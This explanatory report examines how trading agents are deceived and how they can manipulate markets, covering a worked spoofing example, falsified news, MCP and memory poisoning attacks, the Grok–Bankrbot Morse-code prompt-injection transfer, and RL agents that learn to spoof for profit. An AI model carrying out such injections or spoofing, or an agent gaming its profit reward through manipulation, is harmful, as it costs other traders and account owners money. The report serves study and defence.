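# Autonomous Trading Agents as Targets and Instruments of Market Manipulation

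## Order books, market manipulation and trading agents

A trading agent is a program that chooses and places its own orders in a financial market. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote, and others learned their behavior by trial and error. Since early 2026, customers of several retail brokers have also been able to connect a general-purpose language model to their accounts. Market manipulation is conduct that misleads other traders about supply, demand or value, or that pushes a price for an ulterior purpose, usually so that the manipulator can trade on better terms. A manipulator can feed false information to an agent, whose orders then move the price. An agent can also manipulate the market itself, either because its owner built it to or because its training rewarded the behavior.

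### The limit order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. Waiting buy orders are called bids, and waiting sell orders are called offers. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, known as the best bid and best offer, is the spread. To trade immediately, a trader sends an order that the exchange fills from the other side of the book, starting with the best price. Most exchanges fill orders at the same price from oldest to newest. Until an order fills, its owner can change or cancel it at almost no cost.

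Market makers, firms that quote a bid and an offer at the same time and earn the spread, routinely have to cancel quotes that have gone out of date. If an index future jumps, a market maker's offers in related shares become too cheap, and a faster trader will buy at the old price unless the firm cancels first. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, examined four large firms that trade with their own money. Its summary of the findings, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, describes models that continuously re-predict an instrument's value and algorithms that change or cancel orders as the prediction moves. Market makers therefore cancel most of the orders they post, so a high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

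Other traders read waiting orders as information. If buyers are queuing for 50,000 shares and sellers are offering 5,000, a modest burst of buying will exhaust the offers and lift the price, while a seller would have to get through the whole queue of bids to push it down. Traders often condense this into one number, the order-book imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

Here B is the displayed quantity to buy and A is the displayed quantity to sell. The result ranges from −1, when only sell orders are displayed, to +1, when only buy orders are.

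Imbalance is an important input to real trading programs. The AFM's full study, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, is based on a 2022 investigation of high-frequency firms under its supervision. The firms' models used hundreds and sometimes thousands of inputs, mostly built from the quantity in the book, the recent price trend, volatility and imbalance. Firms included the same measure over many time windows, such as imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. More recent values tended to predict better. The models did no fundamental analysis, so a company's earnings and prospects did not enter the forecast. An order that its owner never means to execute affects such a forecast in the same way as any other order.

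### Kinds of manipulation

The main schemes are old, and each has an innocent relative.

| Scheme | What the manipulator does | Legitimate conduct that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Places an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes, usually to suggest demand or supply that is not there. | Market makers cancel most of their orders because prices keep moving. |
| Layering | Spreads false orders over several price levels, so that one side of the book looks deep. | An investor who wants to buy more as a share gets cheaper also posts bids at several prices. |
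| Wash trading | Deliberately trades with itself, creating volume without any change of ownership. | A firm running several strategies from one account can produce such a self-match by accident. |
| Benchmark manipulation | Trades to shift a reference price, such as a closing price, in order to profit on other positions that depend on it. | Index funds buy and sell heavily at the close because they have to match the closing price. |
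| Pump-and-dump | Buys an asset, promotes it misleadingly, and sells to the people who follow. | An investor publishes an honest case for a share he already owns, and later sells it. |
| False news | Spreads a statement known to be untrue and trades on the price move. | Traders pass on rumors they believe, and analysts publish forecasts that turn out wrong. |

An investigator can check whether a news statement is false. For the other types of manipulation in the table, a legitimate trader and a manipulator may send identical orders and differ only in what they wanted or knew. Spoofing is the hardest to identify because its visible part is a large order followed by a cancellation, which is common in ordinary trading.

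### A spoof in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a share has a best bid of $10.00 and a best offer of $10.02, with 5,000 shares on each side and no other orders in the book. The imbalance is (5,000 − 5,000) / 10,000 = 0. A trader could immediately sell 1,000 shares at $10.00 each.

Instead the trader first posts a bid for 20,000 shares at $10.00. Displayed bids now total 25,000 shares against 5,000 offered, and the imbalance rises to 20,000 / 30,000, or 0.67. Programs that use a high imbalance to predict a price rise raise their bids by two cents to $10.02 and their offers to $10.04. The spoofer sells 1,000 shares at $10.02, collecting $10,020 instead of the $10,000 the honest sale would have brought, and cancels the false bid. The book then holds bids for 4,000 shares and offers for 5,000. The imbalance falls to −0.11, the quotes drift back, and whoever bought at $10.02 can resell the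 shares for only $10.00, losing the $20 that the spoofer gained.

The false bid carried some risk, because if it had executed in full, the spoofer would have owned $200,000 of unwanted stock. But it was queued behind the 5,000 shares already waiting at $10.00, so a small sell order would not have reached it, and it was even further back once other buyers had moved up to $10.02. Twenty dollars is a trivial sum for a person trading by hand, but a program can repeat the sequence thousands of times a day.

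Layering changes the result only for some programs. If the spoofer splits the 20,000 shares into four bids of 5,000 at $10.00, $9.99, $9.98 and $9.97, a program that counts all four levels still computes 0.67. One that counts only the best price finds 10,000 shares bid against 5,000 offered and computes 0.33. A spoof's effect therefore depends on the exact inputs of the programs it is meant to fool. The AFM thought firms could partly infer one another's inputs, because they train on similar data and arrive at similar measures.

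### Three kinds of trading agent

The simplest agents run on fixed rules. In an example from the AFM's study, the agent sends a buy order if the forecast price one second from now is higher than the current price. In the oldest version, experienced traders also write the forecasting rule, such as predicting a rise whenever the price has risen more than 1 percent in the past ten seconds. In the version the AFM mostly encountered, a statistical model trained on past data makes the forecast, but the programmer still writes the trading rule. Training reduces the model's forecasting error but does not search for profitable actions, because the programmer has already fixed the actions.

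A reviewer can read that outer rule line by line and rerun the program on recorded data. The forecast inside the rule is less transparent, because imbalance may enter in ten different combinations with other inputs. Firms also regularly re-estimate the weights, which can change how the agent behaves even when nobody has edited the rule. The AFM worried that a spoofer could mislead an agent like this for longer before its owner noticed.

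A reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns which action to take instead of following a rule written by the programmer. The programmer supplies a set of possible actions and a numerical reward, such as profit at the end of the session. The agent tries actions in a simulated or real market and favors those that have led to higher rewards. In the AFM's example, a market maker's agent can bid at any of a hundred price levels. It has learned that, for the current state of the book, bidding at the fifth-best level contributed most to profitable runs, so it bids there. An RL agent can use the same order-book data as a fixed-rule agent, but the programmer doesn't know in advance which action it will take.

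Anyone can inspect an agent's reward, but the reason for a particular order is much harder to recover, so in practice reviewers have to watch what the agent does in tests and then in the market. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, argues in *AI in Trading* (2026) that attempts to explain a model's internal decisions will reach practical limits and that firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs, with controls independent of the model. Trading firms in the AFM's study said much the same about their own algorithms. The regulator replied that when an algorithm seems to have caused disorder, somebody must still explain its behavior in order to judge whether it was legitimate trading. On manipulation, the regulator has the better argument, because a spoofer and a market maker can produce the same outputs.

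Language-model agents read headlines, company filings and social media posts as well as prices, and many keep notes in a memory that persists between sessions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that write an investment thesis, decide how much to buy and place the order. Some of these systems trade with real money. Such an agent's objective is less definite than an RL agent's reward. Its developer trained it to produce text and follow instructions, and the trading goal may be only a sentence in the prompt, although some researchers also tune models directly on trading rewards.

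Language-model trading agents will explain any trade on request, but Ren and colleagues rank these explanations as the weakest grade of evidence, because a stated rationale can be wrong about why the agent acted or which inputs mattered. They also point out that existing oversight of algorithms assumes that someone wrote the decision logic down, that the firm's books capture the system's state, and that an approved version will do the same thing again on the same inputs. Language-model agents violate all three assumptions. Their decisions do not repeat reliably, their memory can contain false information that no risk control checks, and the vendor of a hosted model may update it after the firm has tested it.

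Better evidence has to come from records outside the agent's control. In an invented example from the survey, an agent reports holding 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Researchers have so far collected the wrong records for this purpose. Of the ten kinds the survey compares, studies most often keep the agent's own reasoning and least often keep a rerun on identical inputs. No study recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision.

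### What is in use in late 2026

Professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception, according to a February 2026 briefing by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, as described in the law firm CMS's note *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Most of the machine learning in these systems operates within fixed rules. At the firms studied by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, 80 to 100 percent of algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, though the AFM cautioned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading as a whole.

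FMSB found a similar arrangement across wholesale markets in early 2026. Firms most often used AI to produce an input, such as a price and volume forecast, for an otherwise conventional program that splits up a large order. Some firms also let AI choose the trading venue. Practitioners told FMSB that no such system ran with full autonomy, and that limits on price, order size and losses sat outside the AI layer, where they could stop an order before it reached the market. FMSB relied on its members' descriptions of their own practice, so its findings call for some caution, but the regulators' surveys don't contradict them.

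It is much harder to say how many firms let an RL agent choose live orders. None of the firms in the AFM's 2022 investigation did, although most thought the technique promising. In the first half of 2025, the regulator surveyed 323 Dutch firms for *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), and 13 reported using RL, or 29 percent of those that used machine learning. The survey covered every use of AI, from research to compliance, so the 13 may include firms whose RL programs never handle orders. It also found that 65 percent of the proprietary traders using AI, or about to, applied it to tuning the parameters of trading algorithms. Tuning for profit is a search for higher reward, so some of the concerns about RL could apply even where nobody calls the result an RL agent. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026), a report from a bond-market conference, remarked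 that some in the market may be trying to keep their AI practices quiet.

Large financial firms use language models widely, but still rarely to place orders. FMSB's understanding in February 2026 was that nobody was using generative AI directly in wholesale trading. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026) reports a survey of 131 asset managers from the same month, in which 55 percent had built AI into at least one investment process and 5 percent gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. The 5 percent figure also covers firms whose AI only makes recommendations, so the share that lets AI trade alone is at most 5 percent. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports that agents at UBS can execute a trade once a human adviser has approved it.

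The most recent reports also suggest that trading agents still have limited autonomy. In *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, Lyudvig (2026) wrote in late November that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. A week earlier, in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that traders believed the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Traders have a stake in that forecast, and some of their managers are less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, another article from the trade publication Risk.net, one senior figure wondered whether a desk might prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders.

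Retail trading has moved faster. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that by August 2026 brokers had been connecting language models to customer accounts for about six months. ThinkMarkets sells a plug-in that lets Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT operate a brokerage account, IG Group and eToro have their own versions, and Robinhood's agent accounts drew interest from at least 50,000 customers in their first month. The head of ThinkMarkets said that most people used its plug-in for analysis and research, though trading volume through it was rising. In recent public contests with real money, most models lost money, traded too often and made very different decisions from the same instructions.

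Cryptocurrency exchanges also host bots, and predictions there are the boldest. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, whose company Nansen sells blockchain analytics, predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. So the agents with the least human supervision are appearing first among small customers and in crypto, while the firms that move the most money put hard limits on theirs.

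### Target and instrument

The AFM's 2022 study observed that manipulation needs both "agents manipulating" and "agents being manipulated". A trading agent can fill either role.

A trading agent is a target when someone plants false information in the data it reads and it changes its orders in response. The programs that raised their quotes in the spoofing example were targets, even though their code worked as designed on the data they received. Agents that read the order book are exposed to false orders. Those that read text are also exposed to false news and to prompt injection, which is text planted in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction.

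An agent is an instrument of manipulation when it places the orders that make up the scheme. The person or firm that deployed it may have programmed the spoof, or nobody may have intended one. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes how a self-learning algorithm that needs to sell might learn that posting buy orders first gets it a better price. The algorithm would then repeat those orders because they raised its reward, without assessing whether they mislead anyone.

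A trading agent can be a target and an instrument of manipulation at the same time. In an invented example from the survey by Ren and colleagues, an altered headline announcing an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia reaches an agent's news feed on the first day, and the agent stores a note that the outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 more on the fifth. If the person who altered the headline already owned the stock and sold into those purchases, a detail not in the survey, the deceived agent would also have done the buying that a pump-and-dump requires. Three thousand shares would not move Nvidia's price, but the same orders might move the price of a thinly traded token, as might the orders of several thousand agents reading the same feed.

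An RL agent could go from manipulating a market to being manipulated within a minute. If it has learned that false bids are profitable, it might post one for 20,000 shares and sell at the higher price that results. A rival's false offer could then push the order-book imbalance below zero, and the agent, which still uses imbalance to forecast prices, would lower its own quotes.

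## How trading agents are deceived by false orders, false news and hijacked instructions

The public can add to some of the inputs a trading agent relies on. Any trader can post an order, and anyone can publish a rumor on social media. But to falsify the agent's price tools, its memory or the record of its own holdings, an attacker usually has to break into a system or plant text that the agent will save by itself.

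The attacker usually profits through his own trades. He can buy an asset and then sell it to the deceived agent at a higher price. He can also sell short, which means he sells borrowed shares, uses false news to make the agent sell, and hopes to buy the shares back at a lower price. If the agent can send money out of the account, the attacker may be able to steal it without trading.

### False orders

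As in the earlier spoofing example, a false bid misleads programs that predict prices from imbalance. A firm could protect itself by ignoring imbalance, but it would also lose useful information, because most large bids come from people who want to buy, and prices tend to rise after them. A simulation by David Byrd, covered in the next section, measures what false orders cost traders who follow imbalance.

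A spoof order is an adversarial input, the machine-learning term for data designed to make a model err, and anyone with a trading account can submit one. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang modelled spoofing mathematically in *Spoofing and price manipulation in order-driven markets* (2020), using the imbalance at the best bid and offer. Fabre and Challet object in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) that spoofers rarely post at the best price, because a large seller could fill the false bid. Spoofers instead post further from the best price, where the order still affects the price but probably won't execute.

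To measure that effect, Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the crypto exchange Coinbase. After each new order, the network forecasts how far the price will move in the next second. Most of its inputs are sums over recent limit orders, in which each order counts as

size × e^(−βt) × e^(−ηδ)

Here t is the order's age in seconds and δ is its distance from the middle of the market in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The constant β sets how quickly an order's weight falls with age, and η sets how quickly it falls with distance. The network receives these sums for three values of β and four of η. With η = 0.1, a new bid for $25,000 posted seven basis points away counts as about $12,400. With η = 1, it counts as about $23. The bid would barely affect a trading model that used only the sum with η = 1, but a model that used the sum with η =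 0.1 would treat it as substantial demand.

When Fabre and Challet added hypothetical orders to the recorded book, large bids generally raised the forecast and large offers lowered it. Orders of $50,000 or more within a few basis points of the best price had the strongest effect. Large bitcoin orders also shifted the forecast for ether, so a spoofer could post false bitcoin orders and trade ether. Each estimate averages only ten moments in the data, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

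They then estimated, for every recorded order, whether a spoofer with $100 to trade on the opposite side would have gained on average by posting it. The estimate subtracts the expected loss if the false order executes and the spoofer has to unwind it. By this estimate, 31 percent of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500 would have been profitable to the spoofer, and almost none of those were at the best price.

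The 31 percent is the share of large orders that could have served as profitable spoofs. How many were actually spoofs is unknown, because an order can pass the test even if its owner wanted to trade, and the data don't identify traders. The price moved 0.15 basis points in the second after a large order that passed, compared with 0.05 after one that failed, but a genuine order of the same size might have had the same effect. The paper also dates its data to December 2022 in one place and December 2024 in another. Still, the network uses the same kind of inputs as real trading models, and one order was enough to change its forecast, even at a fairly safe distance from the market price.

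### False news

In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell, then recovered once the agency denied the story. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the drop erased $136 billion of market value in minutes, and they attribute it to automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline.

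*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false inputs still do damage when trading agents use language models, which might do better than the programs of 2013 because they can read a whole sentence and consider its source. The study used adaptive agents, which decide which tools to call and when, and procedural agents, which work through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks in a replay of one October's prices. The researchers falsified one input at a time and changed nothing else.

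| What Yan and colleagues falsified | Adaptive agent's return, clean → attacked | Procedural agent's return, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| News and social posts | 11.59% → 5.26% | no matching clean run → 5.83% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Stored trade history | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

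TradeTrap used historical prices, which the agents' orders could not move, so it measures harm to the agent but not to the market. It also covers only one month and leaves out trading fees. Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

The news attack replaced genuine stories with invented crises and breakthroughs and left prices unchanged. The adaptive agent earned 7.81 percent without news, 11.59 percent with real news and 5.26 percent with false news, so it would have done better ignoring the false news. Its largest single holding peaked at 39 percent of the portfolio without news, 80 percent with real news and 77 percent with false news. The agent therefore already bet heavily on stories when the news was real, and the false stories only directed those bets to the wrong stocks.

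The procedural agent never put more than 19 percent into one stock, apparently because its fixed stages kept its bets small. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83 percent return under false news as close to its clean baseline, but its clean runs elsewhere in the study returned only about 0.9 percent. Without a run on genuine news, we can't tell whether the false stories hurt it.

Wang and Saxena gave each of three language models a position of 300 shares and asked for a single order to buy, sell or hold. They varied the stock, the recent price change and whether the position was already losing money. In half the cases, they added an unsourced report that the SEC, the US securities regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time they received the report, and GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77 percent of cases. Nearly every sale covered the whole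 position. Without the report, GPT-5.6-luna never traded, and the other two traded mainly after price moves.

The models sold everything at once because of one unsourced sentence, which stands out even though a human investor might also sell on news of an investigation. The study has no human comparison, and the prompt gave the models no second source to check.

The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The first was a version of a fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold everything in response. DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of decisions and Gemini in 96 percent when shown the 2013 AP tweet with "the President" in place of Obama's name. Both reacted similarly to a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on those two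 items, nearly always saying the report needed confirmation. On a fake Eli Lilly tweet from 2022, Gemini sold in 97 percent of decisions, DeepSeek in 25 percent and Luna in none.

When Wang and Saxena put Obama's name back into the AP tweet, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions. Most of its other answers named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had apparently memorized the event, which would not help it against a new hoax. Luna's caution is more encouraging, but it didn't extend to the fake press release or, most of the time, to the SEC report.

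### One headline, many agents

One agent selling 300 shares hardly moves a listed company's share price. To estimate the effect of many, Wang and Saxena simulated up to 800 agents in a market for a single asset, alongside traders who bought whenever the price fell below the asset's true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and sold as often as its language model had in the earlier test. It made a decision every four minutes, the fastest time recorded for TradingAgents, a popular open-source design.

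On its own, the false SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's answers, it caused a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in 2 percent of runs. That share rose to 92 percent with 200 agents and 100 percent with 300. With 400 agents, the price fell 9.6 percent on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2 percent of their holdings compared with investors who did nothing. An attacker who had sold the asset short before publishing the headline would have profited without touching any agent's software.

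The speed of the selling matters as much as the amount. In the same simulated market, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 percent. Four hundred agents also own 120,000 shares in total, but they sell them within about four minutes, faster than the other traders can buy. When the researchers had every agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, but 400 still did.

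The simulated asset is about as easy to trade as a thinly traded stock, so crashing a busier market would take more agents. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1 percent of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to own the same stock and rely on the same model's judgment, which is a strong assumption for any one stock on any one day.

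The assumption that all agents work at the same pace matters even more. When the intervals between decisions varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, although 600 did so in 97 percent. Mixing the three models offered much less protection, since 200 agents still caused a crash in 92 percent of runs. The exact threshold is therefore a poor guide to real markets. The mechanism is more convincing, because it requires only that many agents read the same headline and sell everything soon afterwards.

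### Hijacked tools and instructions

Most language-model agents get prices and news and place orders through software tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, points out that a compromised tool can supply false prices or execute a different transaction from the one requested. In both cases, the attack can succeed even if the model reasons correctly.

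Yan and colleagues replaced the adaptive agent's source of prices and news with a false MCP server. On the first day of the attack, the server reported that Microsoft had fallen 61 percent to $200 and Apple 60 percent to $100. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78 percent of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the server reported a full rebound, and the agent sold everything to lock in the gain. On the third day, the agent's reasoning still listed nine Apple shares it had already sold, and it did nothing. With a real broker, the buy orders would have filled at the true market price or not at all. To profit from such an attack, the attacker would have to be on the other side of the agent's trades, which is far easier in a thinly traded token than in Microsoft.

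Prompt injection tells the agent what to do, for example to buy an asset that the attacker owns, whereas false news gives it a bad reason to trade and leaves the decision to the agent. The instruction can arrive in an article or a social post. Mao and colleagues add that it can also be in the name of a crypto token, the note attached to a blockchain transaction, or a message from another agent. Filters that look for instructions may catch some injected instructions, but Wang and Saxena observe that they will miss false news, because it contains no instruction.

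TradeTrap rewrote the agents' own prompts to reverse buy and sell signals, bypassing the harder step of getting malicious instructions into the agents. Its results therefore show what a successful injection might do, not how often one succeeds. The adaptive agent went from 47 trades to 391, at one point put nearly all its money into a single stock, and lost most of its return. It would have done worse with trading fees. The procedural agent traded about as often as before and lost about a third of a small return.

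Wang and Saxena cite a benchmark called LivePI, in which instructions hidden in outside content worked in 10.7 percent of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2 percent against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the benchmark didn't specifically test trading agents. Even the lowest rate would be a serious problem for an agent that reads hundreds of public posts a day, because an attacker can keep trying.

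### False memories and false holdings

A false memory can affect trades for weeks, whereas an injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context. Mao and colleagues warn that the agent's behavior may change so gradually that nobody notices, and Wang and Saxena add that the resulting losses look like ordinary bad luck. The attacker may not need access to the memory file, since many agents save what they read. Wang and Saxena examined the public code of seven trading agents and found that four write memories to disk and later reuse them without checking the contents. In TradingAgents, planted text could pass for a record of a past decision and the lesson the agent drew from it.

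Yan and colleagues tampered with the stored history directly. After some trading sessions, they added fake trades, with realistic times and prices, in which the agent sold its holdings and bought other stocks. Both agents then made poor decisions based on portfolios they didn't own. The adaptive agent earned about a quarter of its normal return, and the procedural agent made a small loss. An attacker could profit if the false history led an agent to buy or sell a stock in which the attacker already had a position, but TradeTrap didn't test this.

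The last attack in the table produced the most dramatic result. The researchers left the true records intact and changed only the holdings that each agent read back. The adaptive agent's tool always reported that the agent owned none of one particular stock, so the agent kept buying more. The procedural agent's tool always reported the same fixed holding, so the agent sold some at each rebalancing. Because the test allowed short selling, those sales built up an enormous short position.

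Share prices rose that month, so the adaptive agent's unintended purchases increased its return from 7.81 to 9.83 percent. The procedural agent had unintentionally bet against the market, and its gain of 0.91 percent became a loss of 61.02 percent.

These results don't show that the adaptive design is safer, because the two agents received opposite falsehoods. In a falling market, the adaptive agent would probably have lost money while the procedural one gained. The adaptive agent was buying and could spend only the cash it had, so the invested share of its money rose from 75 to 88 percent on average. The procedural agent was short selling with no such limit, and its positions averaged more than six times its capital. Yan and colleagues attribute the procedural agent's collapse to fixed logic that trusts its recorded state without checking it, but the adaptive agent didn't check its state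 either. A fair comparison would test both agents with both falsehoods.

Neither agent in the experiment checked its reported holdings against its own recent orders, which would have exposed the problem after one trade. Performance figures can also hide a complete loss of control. An owner who looked only at the adaptive agent's return would have been pleased. The procedural agent's Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility, looked respectable at 1.98 even after the agent had lost most of its money.

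### Missing defenses

Before running their simulation, Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic papers that describe trading-agent designs. They rated each design on nine criteria, including whether it limits losses, reacts quickly to a crash, verifies its news and protects its memory. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and none describes an agent that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before acting on it. Twelve of the 15 received no credit on at least one of the four criteria about market stress.

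Seven of the designs have public code, which the researchers audited with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the seven enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither. Two other programs run code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it. In those two, a planted headline could cause a bad trade and might also give the attacker control of the machine.

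All seven designs are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker without further work. A low rating means only that the paper doesn't describe a defense. FMSB found that professional firms set limits outside the AI, and a careful developer could add such limits to any of these designs. The findings are more worrying for people who copy the code unchanged. By October 2026, TradingAgents alone had more than 100,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks.

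The simulation also tested three defenses against the false headline, each with 400 agents. Without any defense, the average price fall was about 9.6 percent. A rule that froze all orders after a sharp price drop reduced it to 1.1 percent. Limits that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent reduced it only to 3.6 percent, because the agents had already sold much of their stock before the limit applied. Requiring a second source removed the agents' effect entirely.

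That last result assumes the second source is independent. When the check failed for half the agents, for instance because another outlet had copied the story, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. Checking the sender would not have helped much with the four historical hoaxes either. They reached the public through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, all of which looked legitimate.

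Stop-loss orders, a familiar safeguard that automatically sells a holding once its price has fallen by a set amount, made matters much worse. With stop-losses at 3 percent, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of selling triggered the next. Wang and Saxena recommend that a loss limit stop the agent from trading without selling its shares.

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic about controls on individual agents. They argue that if each agent stays within its authority, no check on a single agent will prevent many of them from crashing the market together. They would rely instead on market-wide trading halts and greater variety among models. The simulation supports them on spending limits and permissions, since an agent can sell its own shares without violating either. But it suggests that a simple rule inside each agent can help a great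 deal if the rule responds to the market price. The US exchange pause that Wang and Saxena modeled was no substitute for such a rule, because it didn't start in any of 300 runs with the false headline.

### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

On May 4, 2026, an attacker used a public post to take about 3 billion DRB, a small crypto token, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok could not move the tokens itself. The wallet belonged to a system run by Bankr, a service that lets people trade crypto by writing ordinary sentences, and Bankr's X account, Bankrbot, carried out the commands. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) quotes Bankr's developer as saying that the service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Whoever controls the X account also controls its wallet, but nobody at xAI, Grok's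 developer, managed Grok's wallet.

The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that reportedly let it do more. He then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send the DRB to an address he controlled. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a genuine request from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. The attacker later deleted his post, so the exact wording is uncertain, but CryptoSlate, Bankr and the public record of the transfer agree on the main points.

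Grok had only translated a message, an ordinary task for a chatbot. The serious mistake was letting Grok's public replies authorize payments. According to Bankr's developer, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to prevent such thefts, but that block disappeared when the company rewrote the program. Bankr added a stronger block after the theft.

Estimates of the value range from roughly $150,000 in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* to about $200,000 in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026). The best figure is about $174,000, from Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, because it gives the value at the time of the transfer and comes with the transaction's public record. It also falls within CryptoSlate's range of $155,000 to $200,000. The attacker probably received less,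 since he sold a large quantity of a small token almost immediately.

Bankr's developer said that 80 percent of the funds came back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. The AI-testing company Giskard reports in *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) that the money was returned only after members of that community had identified the attacker. A limit on transfer size or a list of approved recipients would have been more dependable protection.

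### Theft from an agent and manipulation through it

The Grok incident was a theft. The attacker wanted the tokens and got them without misleading anyone about what DRB was worth. His sale then caused what Rivera Campos describes as short-term price volatility, a side effect of selling a large holding in a small market. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, also classifies the case as token theft and harm to property.

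Unlike the other incidents, the AP tweet and the Emulex press release involved false information that moved the price of listed shares. The AP tweet comes closest to a case of deceived trading programs moving a regulated market, but people read it too, and the fall in prices doesn't show how much of the selling came from programs. None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of a deceived language-model agent moving a regulated market. The evidence on that so far comes from Wang and Saxena's simulation.

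Theft and manipulation also call for different defenses. A list of approved recipients would probably have stopped the DRB transfer, but it would not protect a brokerage agent that cannot withdraw money but can still overpay for a share. In a thin market, the two differ little in practice. If an attacker owns most of a token's supply and deceives an agent into buying it, the agent's money reaches him almost as directly as in a transfer, and the purchase looks ordinary in the record. A later section discusses whether the law would treat that as fraud.

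## How a profit-seeking agent can learn to manipulate prices

An RL agent whose reward is profit can learn to manipulate a market even if nobody tells it to. Its orders change prices, some of those changes make its later trades more profitable, and training reinforces the actions that came before the profit. A price rise that the agent caused raises its reward just as much as one caused by good news.

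Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods, makes the process easy to follow. For each situation s and action a, the agent stores a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each action, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ × (the highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

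Suppose the trader in the earlier spoofing example is an RL agent that bought its 1,000 shares at $10.00 and could sell them immediately at the same price, for no profit. While trying random actions, it posts a large bid, other programs raise their quotes, and it sells at $10.02 for a profit of $20. This raises the Q of selling after the quotes have risen. The next time the agent posts a large bid and the quotes rise, it adds some of that value to the Q of posting the bid. After enough repetitions, posting the bid has a Q of about $19.80 if γ is 0.99, while selling immediately still has a Q of zero, so the agent posts the bid first. It learns to cancel the bid in the same way, because bids left in the book sometimes execute and lose money.

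### An agent that discovered spoofing

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a developer who only wanted a profitable program could end up with one that spoofs. The simulated market had 1,010 background traders. Five hundred posted random bids and offers around a private estimate of the share's value, and 500 traded whenever the price departed from their estimates. The remaining ten were high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price moves from order-book imbalance.

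Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand to check that the market could be manipulated. The spoofer followed the same steps as the trader in the example above and made a profit, mostly at the expense of the imbalance traders.

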